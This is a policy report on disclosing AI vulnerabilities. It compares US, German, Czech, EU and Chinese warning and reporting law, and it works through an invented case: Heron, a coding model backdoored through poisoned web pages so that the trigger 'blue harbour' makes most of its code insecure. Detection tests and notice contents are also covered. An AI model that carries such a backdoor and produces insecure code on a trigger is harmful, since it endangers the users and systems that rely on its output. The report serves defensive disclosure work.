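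*Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a 2021 Stanford University working paper by Dempsey and Grotto, had already called for similar changes. It warned that too many organisations were adopting machine learning without knowing how attackers could exploit it. It recommended that federal cybersecurity programmes expressly address the unique vulnerabilities of AI systems, and that AI governance expressly include cybersecurity.

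The government has partly adopted both recommendations, though not necessarily because of them. The 2025 order brought AI into existing vulnerability processes, at least on paper, but didn't specify how officials should handle flaws unique to models. CAISI's tests of agent hijacking made security part of the government's work on AI. The 2026 order also combines AI and security, though it is mainly about using AI to find flaws in ordinary software and assessing what models can do in cyberattacks. Neither order specifies what an agency should do when someone reports a poisoned dataset.

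### What protection does a named company have?

A false warning could ruin a small developer, so it matters whether the developer can respond before publication. US consumer product law generally gives a manufacturer notice before the regulator names it. For instance, if the regulator planned to announce that a toaster catches fire, the manufacturer would normally have a chance to show that the faulty toaster was a counterfeit.

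Sections 652 and 659 give software and AI companies no right to advance notice. In practice, companies often hear first, as OpenAI did about the ChatGPT bypass, because coordinated disclosure is customary. But this custom is easier to abandon than a legal duty would be, especially when the developer is foreign and unpopular.

In December 2019, Congress added a provision that nothing in section 3553 requires notice to a private company before CISA issues a binding directive. For emergency directives, however, CISA's procedures must provide for notice to "potentially affected third parties". Congress didn't specify when that notice has to arrive, so a company might get it after agencies have already switched off its model.

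A company that sues after a warning may have a hard time. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky's challenge to its ban from federal systems. The ruling helps officials who want to keep a suspect model off government computers. It is less useful for predicting a lawsuit over a public warning, because a company can lose private customers as well as federal ones, and CISA's broad discretion under section 659 concerns who receives its information, not whether the information is accurate.

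Companies have somewhat more protection for their secrets. CISA must safeguard security information against unauthorised disclosure, and the department can use the material it receives only for official duties. But section 3553 allows CISA to "access, use, retain, and disclose" information to protect systems from cybersecurity risks, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Congress seems to have been thinking mainly of agencies that were reluctant to share information with CISA. If CISA relied on those words to publish a developer's training methods, the developer would certainly object.

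This conflict should seldom arise, because CISA rarely needs to reveal a company's secrets to give a useful warning. It can publish a file's hash, the affected versions, the effect of the flaw and the mitigations without revealing how the developer built the model. Poisoned data is harder to handle, because warning users that a commercial model was trained on a poisoned dataset might mean revealing which data the developer used, and some developers keep that confidential. CISA could name the dataset publicly and leave the developer to tell its own customers, but it has no power to make the developer tell them.

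A right to advance notice, as in consumer product law, would suit established developers. If a scanner had wrongly flagged a developer's file, the developer could explain the error before an agency repeated it. The rule would work poorly for malicious files, since the uploader could use the time to publish the same code under another name. Many fine-tuned models also come from anonymous accounts, so CISA might not know whom to notify.

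Section 659 already allows CISA's parent department to adopt its own procedures for coordinating disclosure, so it could make this distinction without a new law. Under those procedures, the department could promise identifiable developers a short period to reply, except for files that an analyst has confirmed to be malicious.

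## What do the laws of other countries allow and require?

German law entitles companies to notice before a government agency names their product, whereas US law leaves such notice to custom. Czech law also expressly allows the government to issue warnings, and the government has used this power against an AI company. The European Union now requires suppliers to report flaws that attackers are using. China requires reports too, but restricts whom else a manufacturer may tell.

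### Germany's power to warn

The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) does much the same job in Germany as CISA does in the United States. Its power to warn the public is in section 13 of the BSI Act. Older articles cite section 7, where the power was before the Act was revised. The revised Act took effect on 6 December 2025, according to *Aktuelle Entwicklungen im Bereich Cybersicherheit* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm SZA.

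The bill from the Bundestag, the German parliament, lets BSI warn about malware and about vulnerabilities and other security risks in IT products and services. BSI can name the product and its manufacturer without proof of an attack if there are "sufficient indications" that a vulnerability or malware endangers IT security.

BSI must inform the manufacturer in good time before it publishes a warning, unless advance notice would defeat the warning's purpose or BSI can reasonably assume that the manufacturer has no interest in being told. An established developer would get a chance to explain a scanner's false alarm, but somebody who uploaded a password-stealing model under a false name wouldn't get time to move it. CISA's parent department could adopt much the same rule.

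If the information in a warning turns out to be false, BSI must announce this publicly without delay. After six months, it must also remove any warning that names a product, unless there are still sufficient indications of danger. If it leaves the warning up, it has to review that decision regularly. Six months may be too long for machine learning models, because developers replace them so often. A warning about a hosted chatbot could be out of date within weeks.

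BSI can limit a warning to selected recipients if wider publication would help attackers. It chooses the recipients mainly by how endangered or how reliable they are. For a backdoored model, it could publish the file's hash and give the trigger only to the hospitals and power companies that run the model.

CISA usually has to wait for a developer to volunteer information, but Section 14 of the German Act lets BSI examine products on the market and demand technical details from their manufacturers. Ignoring such a demand is an offence under the final text in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (2025). If a manufacturer refuses to answer, BSI can also tell the public, after giving the manufacturer a chance to comment. BSI could demand training records if it suspected a backdoor, although a foreign developer with no business in Germany might ignore the demand.

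Some German powers go beyond warnings. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) can order a telecommunications provider to send commands that remove a named piece of malware from affected systems, if the danger is serious and the provider can reasonably do it. The interior ministry can ban operators of critical facilities from using critical components from a particular manufacturer. It could ban a model this way only after designating that kind of component as critical in a regulation.

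### Does German law cover models and datasets?

The Act defines a vulnerability as a property of an ICT (information and communications technology) product or service that third parties can exploit to gain access against the owner's wishes or to influence how the product or service works. Including influence makes this definition broader than the US one, which depends on defeating a security control. Someone who alters a stop sign influences how a car's recognition system works, even if the system has no security control to defeat. A chatbot user who gets around a refusal arguably does the same, though a court might ask whether a customer is a "third party".

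Some models may not count as ICT products, a term the Act takes from EU law. A model running in a car or on a company's server is part of a product, but it is less clear whether a file of weights on a download site is a product, and less clear still for a dataset. If BSI knew which products developers had trained on a poisoned dataset, it could avoid the question by warning about those products.

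The Act covers malicious model files more clearly, because its definition of malware includes programs and other IT routines that serve to use data or interfere with computer processes without permission. A deliberately planted backdoor might also count as such a routine.

A proposal in the Lobbyregister (2026), parliament's register of lobbying, would have limited section 13 to flaws that can be patched, but parliament kept the reference to other security risks. The narrower version would have made it hard to warn about adversarial inputs, which have no complete fix. However, the paragraph on naming a product mentions only vulnerabilities and malware, so BSI would probably have to classify a model's flaw as one of these before naming the model.

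### The Kaspersky case

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) usually warns about a product when its manufacturer has done too little about a known vulnerability, according to the agency's *Warnings concerning vulnerabilities in information technology products and services*. In 2022 it warned about a product without showing that it had a technical flaw.

On 15 March, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, BSI advised against using antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. BSI explained that antivirus programs have far-reaching access to a computer, so users must be able to trust the manufacturer. In the warning, BSI (2022) argued that a Russian manufacturer could carry out attacks, be forced to do so, or have its systems misused by attackers without its knowledge. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) observed that BSI had no proof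 of a concrete threat from the products, and found it unclear which part of section 7 BSI had relied on.

Kaspersky's German company asked the Administrative Court in Cologne on 21 March to stop the warning and have it revoked. The court refused on 1 April, and the appeal court in Münster dismissed the company's appeal on 28 April, according to BornCity's *OLG court ruling*. B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky vs. BSI* reports that the appeal judges found sufficient indications of danger. They accepted BSI's view that the conduct of Russian forces and intelligence services, together with threats against Germany, created a considerable risk of a successful attack.

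The judges found it enough for BSI to show that the product had great power over its users' computers and that a hostile state might exploit it. BSI didn't have to point to faulty code. The judges considered antivirus programs to have security gaps simply because of how they work, according to the title of a legal commentary that Kaspersky cites in a policy paper. An attacker would want the same access that makes such a program useful.

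Kaspersky then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which declined to take the case on 2 June 2022. The court noted that the lower court had made only a summary assessment and that Kaspersky first had to pursue the main case, which was still undecided (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2022). None of these decisions followed a full examination of the facts, so they support BSI less firmly than they seem to.

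The warning was still up almost four years later. In January 2026, Michels, Kaspersky's public affairs director for Europe, demanded in *Kaspersky-Warnung* that BSI remove it under the new six-month rule. He argued that no incident had confirmed BSI's fears and that outside auditors had checked the company's processes. He also quoted minutes of a BSI management meeting on 8 December 2025, two days after the new Act took effect, in which one official objected that withdrawing the warning would raise doubts for no reason and the vice-president said that the grounds for the warning still existed.

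Michels, who chose these extracts, works for the company that wants the warning removed. Even so, the first official's remark suggests that an agency may be reluctant to remove a warning partly because doing so would look like admitting a mistake. The lack of incidents doesn't settle whether BSI was right, since a state able to control such software might save that ability for a war.

### Would the same reasoning cover a downloaded model?

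The Kaspersky reasoning applies to an AI agent that runs on its developer's servers and can read a user's files, because the developer can change the agent at any time and a government could pressure the developer.

Unlike Kaspersky's software, a downloaded model stays the same until the user replaces it, so a hostile government would have to put a backdoor in the weights before the download. The weights also have no access of their own to the user's system, so running the model without tools or an internet connection is much less risky than using Kaspersky's software.

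BSI could argue that a developer under pressure might plant a backdoor in its next release and that today's scanners would probably miss it. This argument applies to nearly every model from an unfriendly country, so it supports general advice about suppliers better than a warning about one file. A court might accept it for a model that helps run a power station but not for one that translates menus.

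The argument is weakest for a dataset, which has no access to anyone's computer. Investigators can also read its documents, so BSI should have to show at least some of the poisoned examples before naming the dataset.

### The Czech warning about DeepSeek

The Czech National Cyber and Information Security Agency (NÚKIB)'s *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), dated 9 July, covers the Chinese company's apps, websites and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' programs use its models. The warning applies to devices that connect to Czechia's most important computer systems. It exempts security testing and research, as well as DeepSeek's open-source models if people run them locally and the models can't communicate with the company's servers.

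In its warning, NÚKIB relied heavily on Chinese law. It cited a 2017 act that requires every citizen and organisation to support intelligence work, and a company law that gives the Communist Party influence inside private firms. It also listed DeepSeek's apparent ties to the government, such as its founder's attendance at a symposium hosted by the prime minister. Some of this evidence is thin. For instance, NÚKIB counted DeepSeek's offices in government-supported technology districts as a sign of closer ties, but many harmless companies must have offices in such districts too.

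DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some data about users' devices unencrypted, used an outdated encryption method and had encryption keys written into its code. The Android app had known weaknesses that let malicious apps show fake login screens or let attackers modify the app without invalidating its digital signature. Analysts also found an unprotected DeepSeek database with more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. NÚKIB added that the app almost certainly collected everything users typed and stored it in China, where the authorities could access it.

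None of these problems is in the model's weights. NÚKIB did object that DeepSeek's answers distort facts in favour of the Chinese government, but it treated this separately from its reasons for the warning.

The warning binds organisations that must take security measures under the Czech Cyber Security Act, including operators of critical infrastructure. They must rate the threat as "High" in their risk analyses and respond with adequate protections (NÚKIB, 2025). They can choose the protections, so the warning isn't a ban. CISA's warnings put no comparable duty on private companies. NÚKIB also recommended that people in high political or public positions avoid the products altogether. The government separately banned them from state-owned devices, with the same exemption for local models, and gave 30 days to comply.

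Two months after the exemption, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself and found that the model was easy to hijack and its safeguards were easy to bypass. This does not contradict the exemption, because NÚKIB was mostly worried about data reaching China. But a Czech hospital, for example, might take the exemption to mean that a local copy was safe.

The exemption also requires a model's "entire source code" to be public and open to analysis. A strict official could argue that publishing the weights isn't enough, because weights aren't readable code.

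Czech law could probably support a warning about a downloadable model or a dataset, though on different grounds. NÚKIB can issue a warning when it learns of a "cyber security threat", and the threat need not come from a single product. NÚKIB's *Warning* (2025) of 3 September covered transfers of system and user data to China in general. If NÚKIB can warn about a practice, it could presumably warn about training models on a poisoned dataset. It would need evidence of the poisoning, because the data-transfer argument doesn't apply to a dataset, which sends nothing to anyone.

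### The EU's duty to report

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. These reports can alert agencies to flaws they would otherwise not know to warn about. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the reporting deadlines.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
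|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a corrective measure is available | Within a month |

Manufacturers report through a single online platform. Open-source software stewards must also report, to the extent that they are involved in developing a product, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Cyber Resilience Act's full technical requirements don't apply until December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

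The law firm Freshfields notes that the reporting duty also covers products that were on the market before then. The duty continues even after the manufacturer stops supporting a product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. This could matter a lot for machine learning, since a camera or a car may run the same model for years after support ends.

If a camera company learned at 9 a.m. on a Monday that burglars were using a backdoor in its person detector, it would have to send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a full notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. These deadlines would apply even if it hadn't yet found the poisoned training data. The final report could come much later, because the company might need months to retrain the detector.

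Manufacturers may find it hard to tell when the reporting deadline starts to run. Addleshaw Goddard explains that a manufacturer can become aware of a flaw through a customer complaint or a media report, as well as through its own engineers. But a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that somebody malicious has used it. If a customer complains that the camera missed an intruder, the company may reasonably take this for an ordinary mistake, since every detector makes some. Manufacturers will therefore probably report few adversarial inputs under this duty. The duty also doesn't cover a backdoor that a researcher has demonstrated but no attacker has used.

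### Which models are "products with digital elements"?

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", which NCSC Ireland describes as hardware and software products made available on the EU market. The camera qualifies, and its maker can't avoid reporting by arguing that the flaw is in the weights, because the weights are part of the product it sold.

A model that a company sells on its own probably qualifies as software, at least when it comes with the code needed to run it. Whether a file that contains only weights qualifies is less certain, as it is under US law. A chatbot that customers reach only through a website is hard to classify as a product.

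A dataset is even less likely to qualify by itself. A list of captions and web addresses isn't hardware, and it doesn't run as software does. If the dataset had poisoned the camera's detector, the camera company would have to report the exploited flaw in its camera, but the dataset's curator probably wouldn't have to report anything.

Free open-weight releases are the most important gap. ENISA's factsheet describes the duty to report as applying to products "sold in the EU market", so a student who uploads a fine-tuned model for free is unlikely to have that duty. An organisation that maintains open-source software for commercial products might have the narrower duty of a steward. A company that builds a free model into a product it sells would be the manufacturer of that product. It might then be the only party in the supply chain with a duty to report, although it knows less about the model's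 training than anyone who worked on it.

The reports go to authorities, and many will describe flaws that have no patch yet. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, calls the collection of reports a powerful defensive tool but also "an extraordinary target". As its title indicates, the EU has adopted a rule that lets authorities delay disclosure.

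### China's control of disclosure

China's 2021 rules on flaws in network products raise the concern that the government might misuse the vulnerability reports it receives. According to NÚKIB's warning about DeepSeek, manufacturers must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of discovering it. That ministry passes the finding to the Ministry of State Security, which runs Chinese intelligence, and to other institutions. Manufacturers may not disclose the flaw to foreign organisations or individuals. NÚKIB was building a case against a Chinese company, so its summary of the rules may leave out exceptions.

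The EU's first deadline is shorter, at 24 hours, but it applies only after attackers have started using a flaw, whereas the Chinese duty, as NÚKIB describes it, begins with discovery. Meta, for example, confirmed the React flaw three days before the fix came out. A Chinese company in Meta's position would have had to tell the ministry within two days, before its users could install the fix. Under the EU rules, the company would have had to report only once it learned of attacks, and CISA didn't list any until the flaw was already public.

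Early reports could help a government protect its own networks, but could also give its hackers flaws that nobody has fixed. NÚKIB links the Ministry of State Security to APT31, a hacking group that it says has attacked a network of the Czech foreign ministry since 2022. That makes the worry about hacking reasonable, but NÚKIB gives no example of a reported flaw that was later used in an attack. Western agencies, including Britain's GCHQ, also keep some flaws secret for their own use.

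If the rules cover models, they weaken the case for NÚKIB's exemption. Suppose a Chinese developer discovered that poisoned training data had put a backdoor in its open-weight model. The developer would have to tell the ministry within two days and couldn't warn a Czech hospital that runs a local copy. The hospital's data would stay in the building, but Chinese intelligence might know how to trigger the backdoor without the hospital being aware of it.

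Chinese developers sometimes discuss problems with foreigners. DeepSeek, for example, sent CERT/CC a statement about the safeguard bypass in the April 2025 note. But an outsider had found that bypass, so the episode is weak evidence of what DeepSeek would do if its own engineers found a serious flaw.

### Reporting duties, publication and remedies

A company that BSI names in a warning can, among other options, sue to have the warning withdrawn. A teaching case from the legal publisher Mohr Siebeck (2026) bases the lawsuit on a right to have the consequences of unlawful official action removed, which German law recognises by custom rather than statute. The lawsuit falls under public law because only BSI, as a state body, has the power to issue such a warning.

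The company can also sue the state for damages. Michels threatened such a suit in 2026 and put the losses of Kaspersky and its partners in the high hundreds of millions, but he gave no breakdown in his letters. In 2022 the Constitutional Court had noted that Kaspersky's sales figures differed from those the company had given the lower courts, and that sales had begun to fall when the war broke out, before the warning. A small developer with one popular model might find it easier to show what a warning had cost, but harder to pay for years of litigation.

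If somebody reports a flaw that isn't yet public, BSI must pass the details to the responsible manufacturer without delay so that the manufacturer can fix it, even if BSI publishes nothing. The Act also requires BSI to publish a description of this procedure on 6 December 2026, a year after the law took effect.

| Legal system | Who must report | Who may publish | What a named supplier can do |
|---|---|---|---|
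| Germany | Manufacturers must answer BSI's questions, and BSI must pass reported flaws to them | BSI, including the product's name | Usually gets advance notice; can seek correction, removal or damages |
| Czech Republic | The DeepSeek warning puts no reporting duty on the supplier | NÚKIB, including the product's name | The warning mentions no right to advance notice or appeal |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, and some open-source stewards, once attackers use a flaw | National agencies under their own laws, such as BSI | A report to the platform doesn't publicly accuse anyone |
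| China, as NÚKIB describes it | Manufacturers, within two days of discovering a flaw | Manufacturers can't disclose flaws to foreigners | NÚKIB describes no remedy |

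## How would a report travel from its finder to a public warning?

A report about a backdoored model could reach the public today, because CERT/CC accepts reports about AI and has published notes on flaws in models. But nobody has an easy way to find everyone who uses altered copies of a model, and the analysts who would handle the case are already overloaded.

In this invented example, a mid-sized company has released Heron, an open-weight model that writes code. Two hosting sites offer it, and other people have published 400 derivative models. A university researcher discovers that Heron has the same backdoor as the coding assistant in the earlier example. The phrase "blue harbour" raises the number of programs with a security hole from three in 200 to 180 in 200.

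### Where should the report go?

The researcher could write to Heron's developer, the hosting sites or a coordinator. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, found that many AI researchers didn't know about the existing channels, even those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some people post safeguard bypasses on social media instead, so attackers learn of them as soon as developers do.

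Heron's developer probably has an address for reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found no public channel at 36% of them. That share was only 8% among companies that provide models, but 68% among data science and machine learning platforms, the highest of any group. The study covered established companies, so the hobbyists who made many of Heron's derivatives are probably much harder to reach.

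A company with a reporting channel may still reject the report. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Six of the seven policies that mentioned data poisoning covered reports about it, but eight of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks excluded them. A few companies also excluded problems they couldn't patch, which might include a backdoor in weights that people have already downloaded. The researcher therefore shouldn't rely on the developer alone.

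A finder who reports to several organisations usually has to fill in several forms. Longpre and colleagues found that these ranged from seven fields, on one of OpenAI's forms, to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Most asked for the model's name but had no separate field for its version. That would be a serious omission for Heron, because some of its versions may be clean.

FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre's team built, replaces these forms with one. The researcher first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess as evidence. Her answers determine which questions follow. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. It produces a machine-readable report that she can keep or send to the developers, coordinators and databases she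 chooses. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, so it has no collection of unfixed flaws for an attacker to steal.

Once the researcher tagged Heron as the affected model, FLARE-AI would add Heron's developer to the report's recipients. It wouldn't find the makers of the 400 derivatives, because Longpre's team deferred work on flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data. The team also hadn't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes. However, CERT/CC, MITRE and Hugging Face helped develop it, and several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it, so it has a better chance of adoption than most new reporting forms.

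For now, the researcher's best option is to contact the developer and CERT/CC on the same day. CERT/CC takes reports through VINCE, a CISA-sponsored online platform. She can stay anonymous by using an account that doesn't identify her, though that may limit her part in later discussions. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* lists AI among the technologies it covers and states that flaws reported this way don't go through the US equities review, so officials shouldn't be considering whether to keep the backdoor secret for use in spying.

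### Could the researcher get into legal trouble?

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or damaging one. Musser and colleagues, reporting on a July 2022 workshop held by CSET and Stanford, wrote that it is unclear whether the law covers some attacks on models, because the attacker never breaks into a computer. The rule on damage might still apply, since the law defines damage to include any impairment of a program or its data.

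The researcher downloaded Heron and tested it on her own machine, so her risk under this law seems low. It would rise if she typed "blue harbour" into a bank's coding assistant to find out whether the bank used Heron, so she should leave that test to the bank.

Companies can offer researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the NSA and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, includes sample wording. Under that wording, if somebody else sues the researcher, the supplier promises only to make it known that it authorised her work. Heron's developer could therefore do little to protect her from a company that had built a product on Heron. Piao and colleagues found safe harbour clauses in 67% of the policies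 that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of the others.

The workshop's participants advised against a new law on hacking AI. They thought that other laws probably already cover malicious attacks and that a new one would probably be too broad, a long-standing complaint about the existing law.

### Does Gold Eagle take flaws in models?

VINCE is also the intake point for Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury runs Gold Eagle with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. When Gold Eagle launched in July, the White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse had already begun taking in and prioritising vulnerabilities from across industries.

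The government set up Gold Eagle because AI tools now find software flaws faster than people can check them. In a fact sheet quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), CISA described it as software for taking in, validating and removing duplicates from "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting". This appears to mean reports that people produce with AI, rather than reports about AI. President Trump's executive order likewise directed officials to coordinate the search for "software vulnerabilities". Neither description mentions weights, datasets or model files. Gold Eagle apparently wasn't designed for a case like Heron, though neither description excludes one.

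The report could still get through, because CERT/CC handles AI cases that arrive through the same platform. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would use automation and AI to prioritise reports before passing them to CERT/CC. An automated tool might look for a faulty line of code, find none in a file of weights and give the report a low priority. To prevent this, the form could include a box for models, datasets and model files, and an analyst who understands machine learning could read every report with that box ticked.

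Experts doubted that Gold Eagle would do much even for ordinary software. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, expected researchers around the world to keep reporting directly to maintainers. She argued that the Treasury lacks the relationships needed to coordinate reports, and that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract hackers. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that getting industry to take part could be one of the biggest challenges.

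Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, thought few people would report to Gold Eagle first, but saw a use for it when a flaw needs national coordination. His company has its own coordination project, so he isn't neutral. Still, Heron fits his description well, and the Treasury's contacts with banks could help CERT/CC reach some of the model's largest users. The Pentagon's role is more awkward because the exemption from equities review is older than Gold Eagle, and the researcher could reasonably ask whether it still applies.

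### Checking the report and finding who is responsible

CERT/CC should first confirm that the report is credible. The CVE Program says participants at the July 2026 forum on AI-enabled discovery described polished reports with invented evidence or references to files that don't exist. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, presented a tool that checks whether the files and functions named in a report are real.

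An analyst can check a model the same way, by confirming that the hash in the report matches Heron's file and then trying ten prompts that contain the trigger. If the report is right, about nine of the ten programs should have the hole. A clean model would produce two or more faulty programs only about 1% of the time. If the quick check supports the report, CERT/CC can ask a second laboratory to repeat the full test with controls. CAISI would be a natural choice, since it ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines in 2025.

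Next, CERT/CC must work out where the backdoor came from. If the hosting site's file differs from the developer's original, somebody may have tampered with the copy, and the site can replace it. Suppose the two files match, and the trigger works in versions 1.0 to 1.2 but not in version 0.9. Then the backdoor probably entered during the training that produced version 1.0. The developer searches the data it added for that version and finds 300 web pages of sample code that contain both the phrase and the security hole.

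The developer may have collected the pages in good faith, but it is now responsible for fixing Heron. If other companies used the same pages, their models may have the backdoor too, and CERT/CC would need to warn the dataset's curator. The developer isn't a CNA, so CERT/CC can assign the CVE ID itself.

Responsibility for the derivatives is much less clear, and some of their makers may have stopped maintaining them. Ordinary software has a similar problem. Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that AI tools are finding flaws in abandoned projects where it is unclear who should assign a number. He said last-resort organisations may have to assign a number first and transfer the record when they identify the owner. CERT/CC could similarly list Heron's derivatives in its own notice until their makers respond.

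### Who hears first, and for how long is it secret?

CISA and its partners advise suppliers to acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two or three business days, and to let the researcher check the fix. They also advise against blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes, in which a supplier repairs a flaw without telling anyone. A silent fix would work especially badly for Heron, because the makers of its derivatives would have no reason to check their own models. Replacing version 1.2 with a clean file would protect only the people who downloaded it afterwards.

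Every extra person who knows about the backdoor makes a leak more likely. If each of n organisations independently has a probability q of leaking the news, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose q is 1%. With five organisations involved (the university, the developer, the second laboratory and the two hosting sites), the risk of a leak is about 5%. Adding 40 large users raises it to 36%. CERT/CC should therefore tell the large users last, a few days before publication, which leaves less time for a leak.

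| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher reports the backdoor to the developer and CERT/CC |
| 3 | The developer replies, and CERT/CC finishes its quick check |
| 10 | The second laboratory confirms the backdoor |
| 12 | CERT/CC tells both hosting sites, which start testing the derivatives |
| 25 | CERT/CC tells 40 large users |
| 30 | CERT/CC publishes the notice |
| 90 | CERT/CC reviews the notice |

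If the news leaks or somebody starts using the backdoor, CERT/CC should publish at once. If the developer never replies, CISA may disclose a flaw as early as 45 days after the first attempt to contact the developer, even without a patch.

Retraining Heron could take months, but users don't need to wait, because they can go back to version 0.9 or switch to another model. The schedule should therefore depend mainly on how long it takes to test the derivatives. A longer delay would leave more people using code with security holes.

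CERT/CC may struggle to find the 40 large users. At the 2022 workshop, people from industry and government said they would benefit from regular exchanges about attacks on AI, but no network for this existed. Musser and colleagues reported that organisations rarely share what they learn about flaws in AI systems, even with other companies in their supply chain, and blamed bureaucratic, policy and cultural barriers. CERT/CC might have to compile its list by hand from the developer's paying customers, the Treasury's contacts and the hosting sites' records.

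The workshop also found that many security teams lack the machine learning expertise to recognise an attack on a model. If criminals had been using "blue harbour" for months, their victims might have seen only a series of ordinary break-ins. CERT/CC therefore shouldn't treat the absence of reported attacks as good evidence that nobody else knows the trigger.

### Which derivatives are affected?

Fine-tuning may have weakened or removed the backdoor in some of the 400 derivatives. The hosting sites are well placed to test for it because they already have the files. They could give each derivative 100 programming tasks that include the trigger, automatically check the resulting code for the security hole, and flag any model that produces the hole at least five times.

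In this example, a clean model makes the mistake by accident in 1.5% of programs, which gives it about a 2% chance of being flagged. If all 400 derivatives were clean, the test would still flag about seven, so the sites should repeat it on every flagged model before anyone names it. The test would miss a derivative in which the trigger works only 10% of the time about once in 100 tries. The first round for all 400 derivatives involves checking 40,000 short programs, which a computer can do with little human help.

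The test works only on derivatives that the sites can recognise. Some uploaders name the model they started from, but others don't, and a merged model may derive from several others. Many copies will also be inside commercial products or on company servers.

An inventory of AI components would help most with these hidden copies. Software companies can already give customers a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. But Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat explained at the CVE Program's forum that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in one component to the products that contain it. Olandt suggested including a standard reference to each component's original source, so that companies can search for it directly.

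An inventory for AI would list models and datasets in the same way. Each entry would need the file's hash, its source, its parent models and the product that uses it. Suppose a bank has bought a code-review tool that runs on QuickFix, the supplier's fine-tuned version of Heron. A search for Heron's hash would find nothing, because fine-tuning changed the file. But if the supplier's inventory named Heron as the parent of QuickFix, the bank would find QuickFix within minutes. Musser and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how widespread vulnerable systems were, partly because there was no standard way to track models and datasets.

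Before publication, CERT/CC could ask large companies, without explaining why, to search these inventories for Heron. After publication, every owner could run the same search. An inventory can't help if someone along the chain failed to record the parent, and few hobbyists are likely to keep one.

### What should the notice contain?

The July 2026 guidance by CISA and its partners lists what a good advisory includes. The advisory should describe the flaw and its root cause, name the affected versions and help customers assess their risk. It should also report whether attackers are using the flaw, give fixes and mitigations, include the CVE ID and credit the researcher if she agrees. All of this applies to Heron, but a notice about a model also needs to give the model's lineage, the level of confidence in each finding and an expiry date.

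| Field | Entry in the Heron notice |
|---|---|
| Artefact and version | Heron 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with the SHA-256 hash of each file. The trigger has no effect in version 0.9. |
| Lineage | Of 400 known derivatives, 230 are affected, 110 showed no sign of the backdoor and 60 are untested. A linked list names them all. |
| Evidence | With the trigger, 180 of 200 programs had the security hole. Without it, three of 200 did. A second laboratory got similar results. |
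| Confidence | High that the backdoor exists and that poisoned web pages caused it. Nobody knows who wrote the pages. |
| Known attacks | None reported, but victims may not have recognised one. |
| Affected uses | Writing or editing code, especially if an agent runs it without human review. |
| Mitigation | Go back to version 0.9 or use another model. Check code that Heron has already written. Until then, have a person review new code. |
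| Expiry | CERT/CC will review the notice after 60 days. It expires after 180 days unless CERT/CC renews it. |

The advice to check existing code is easy to forget, but deleting Heron won't fix the security holes in programs it has already written. A company that has used Heron for a year may spend more on finding and repairing that code than on any other part of its response.

The "affected uses" entry also helps each company judge its own risk, whereas a severity score is the same for every company. A company that uses Heron only to explain old code to new staff faces little risk from this backdoor, while one whose agent writes and installs software overnight should stop the agent immediately.

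The notice leaves out the trigger phrase. CERT/CC can give it privately to the hosting sites, the developer and large users who need to test their own derivatives. Others can submit a model to a hosting site for testing. Withholding the phrase only gives users some extra time, since the poisoned web pages contain it.

CERT/CC should publish the notice on an open web page and in the Common Security Advisory Framework, a machine-readable format that CISA and its partners recommend. Security tools could then automatically compare the list of hashes with a company's inventory. CISA and agencies in other countries could repeat the notice on their own sites, as the July guidance says they often do.

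### How does CERT/CC correct or withdraw a notice?

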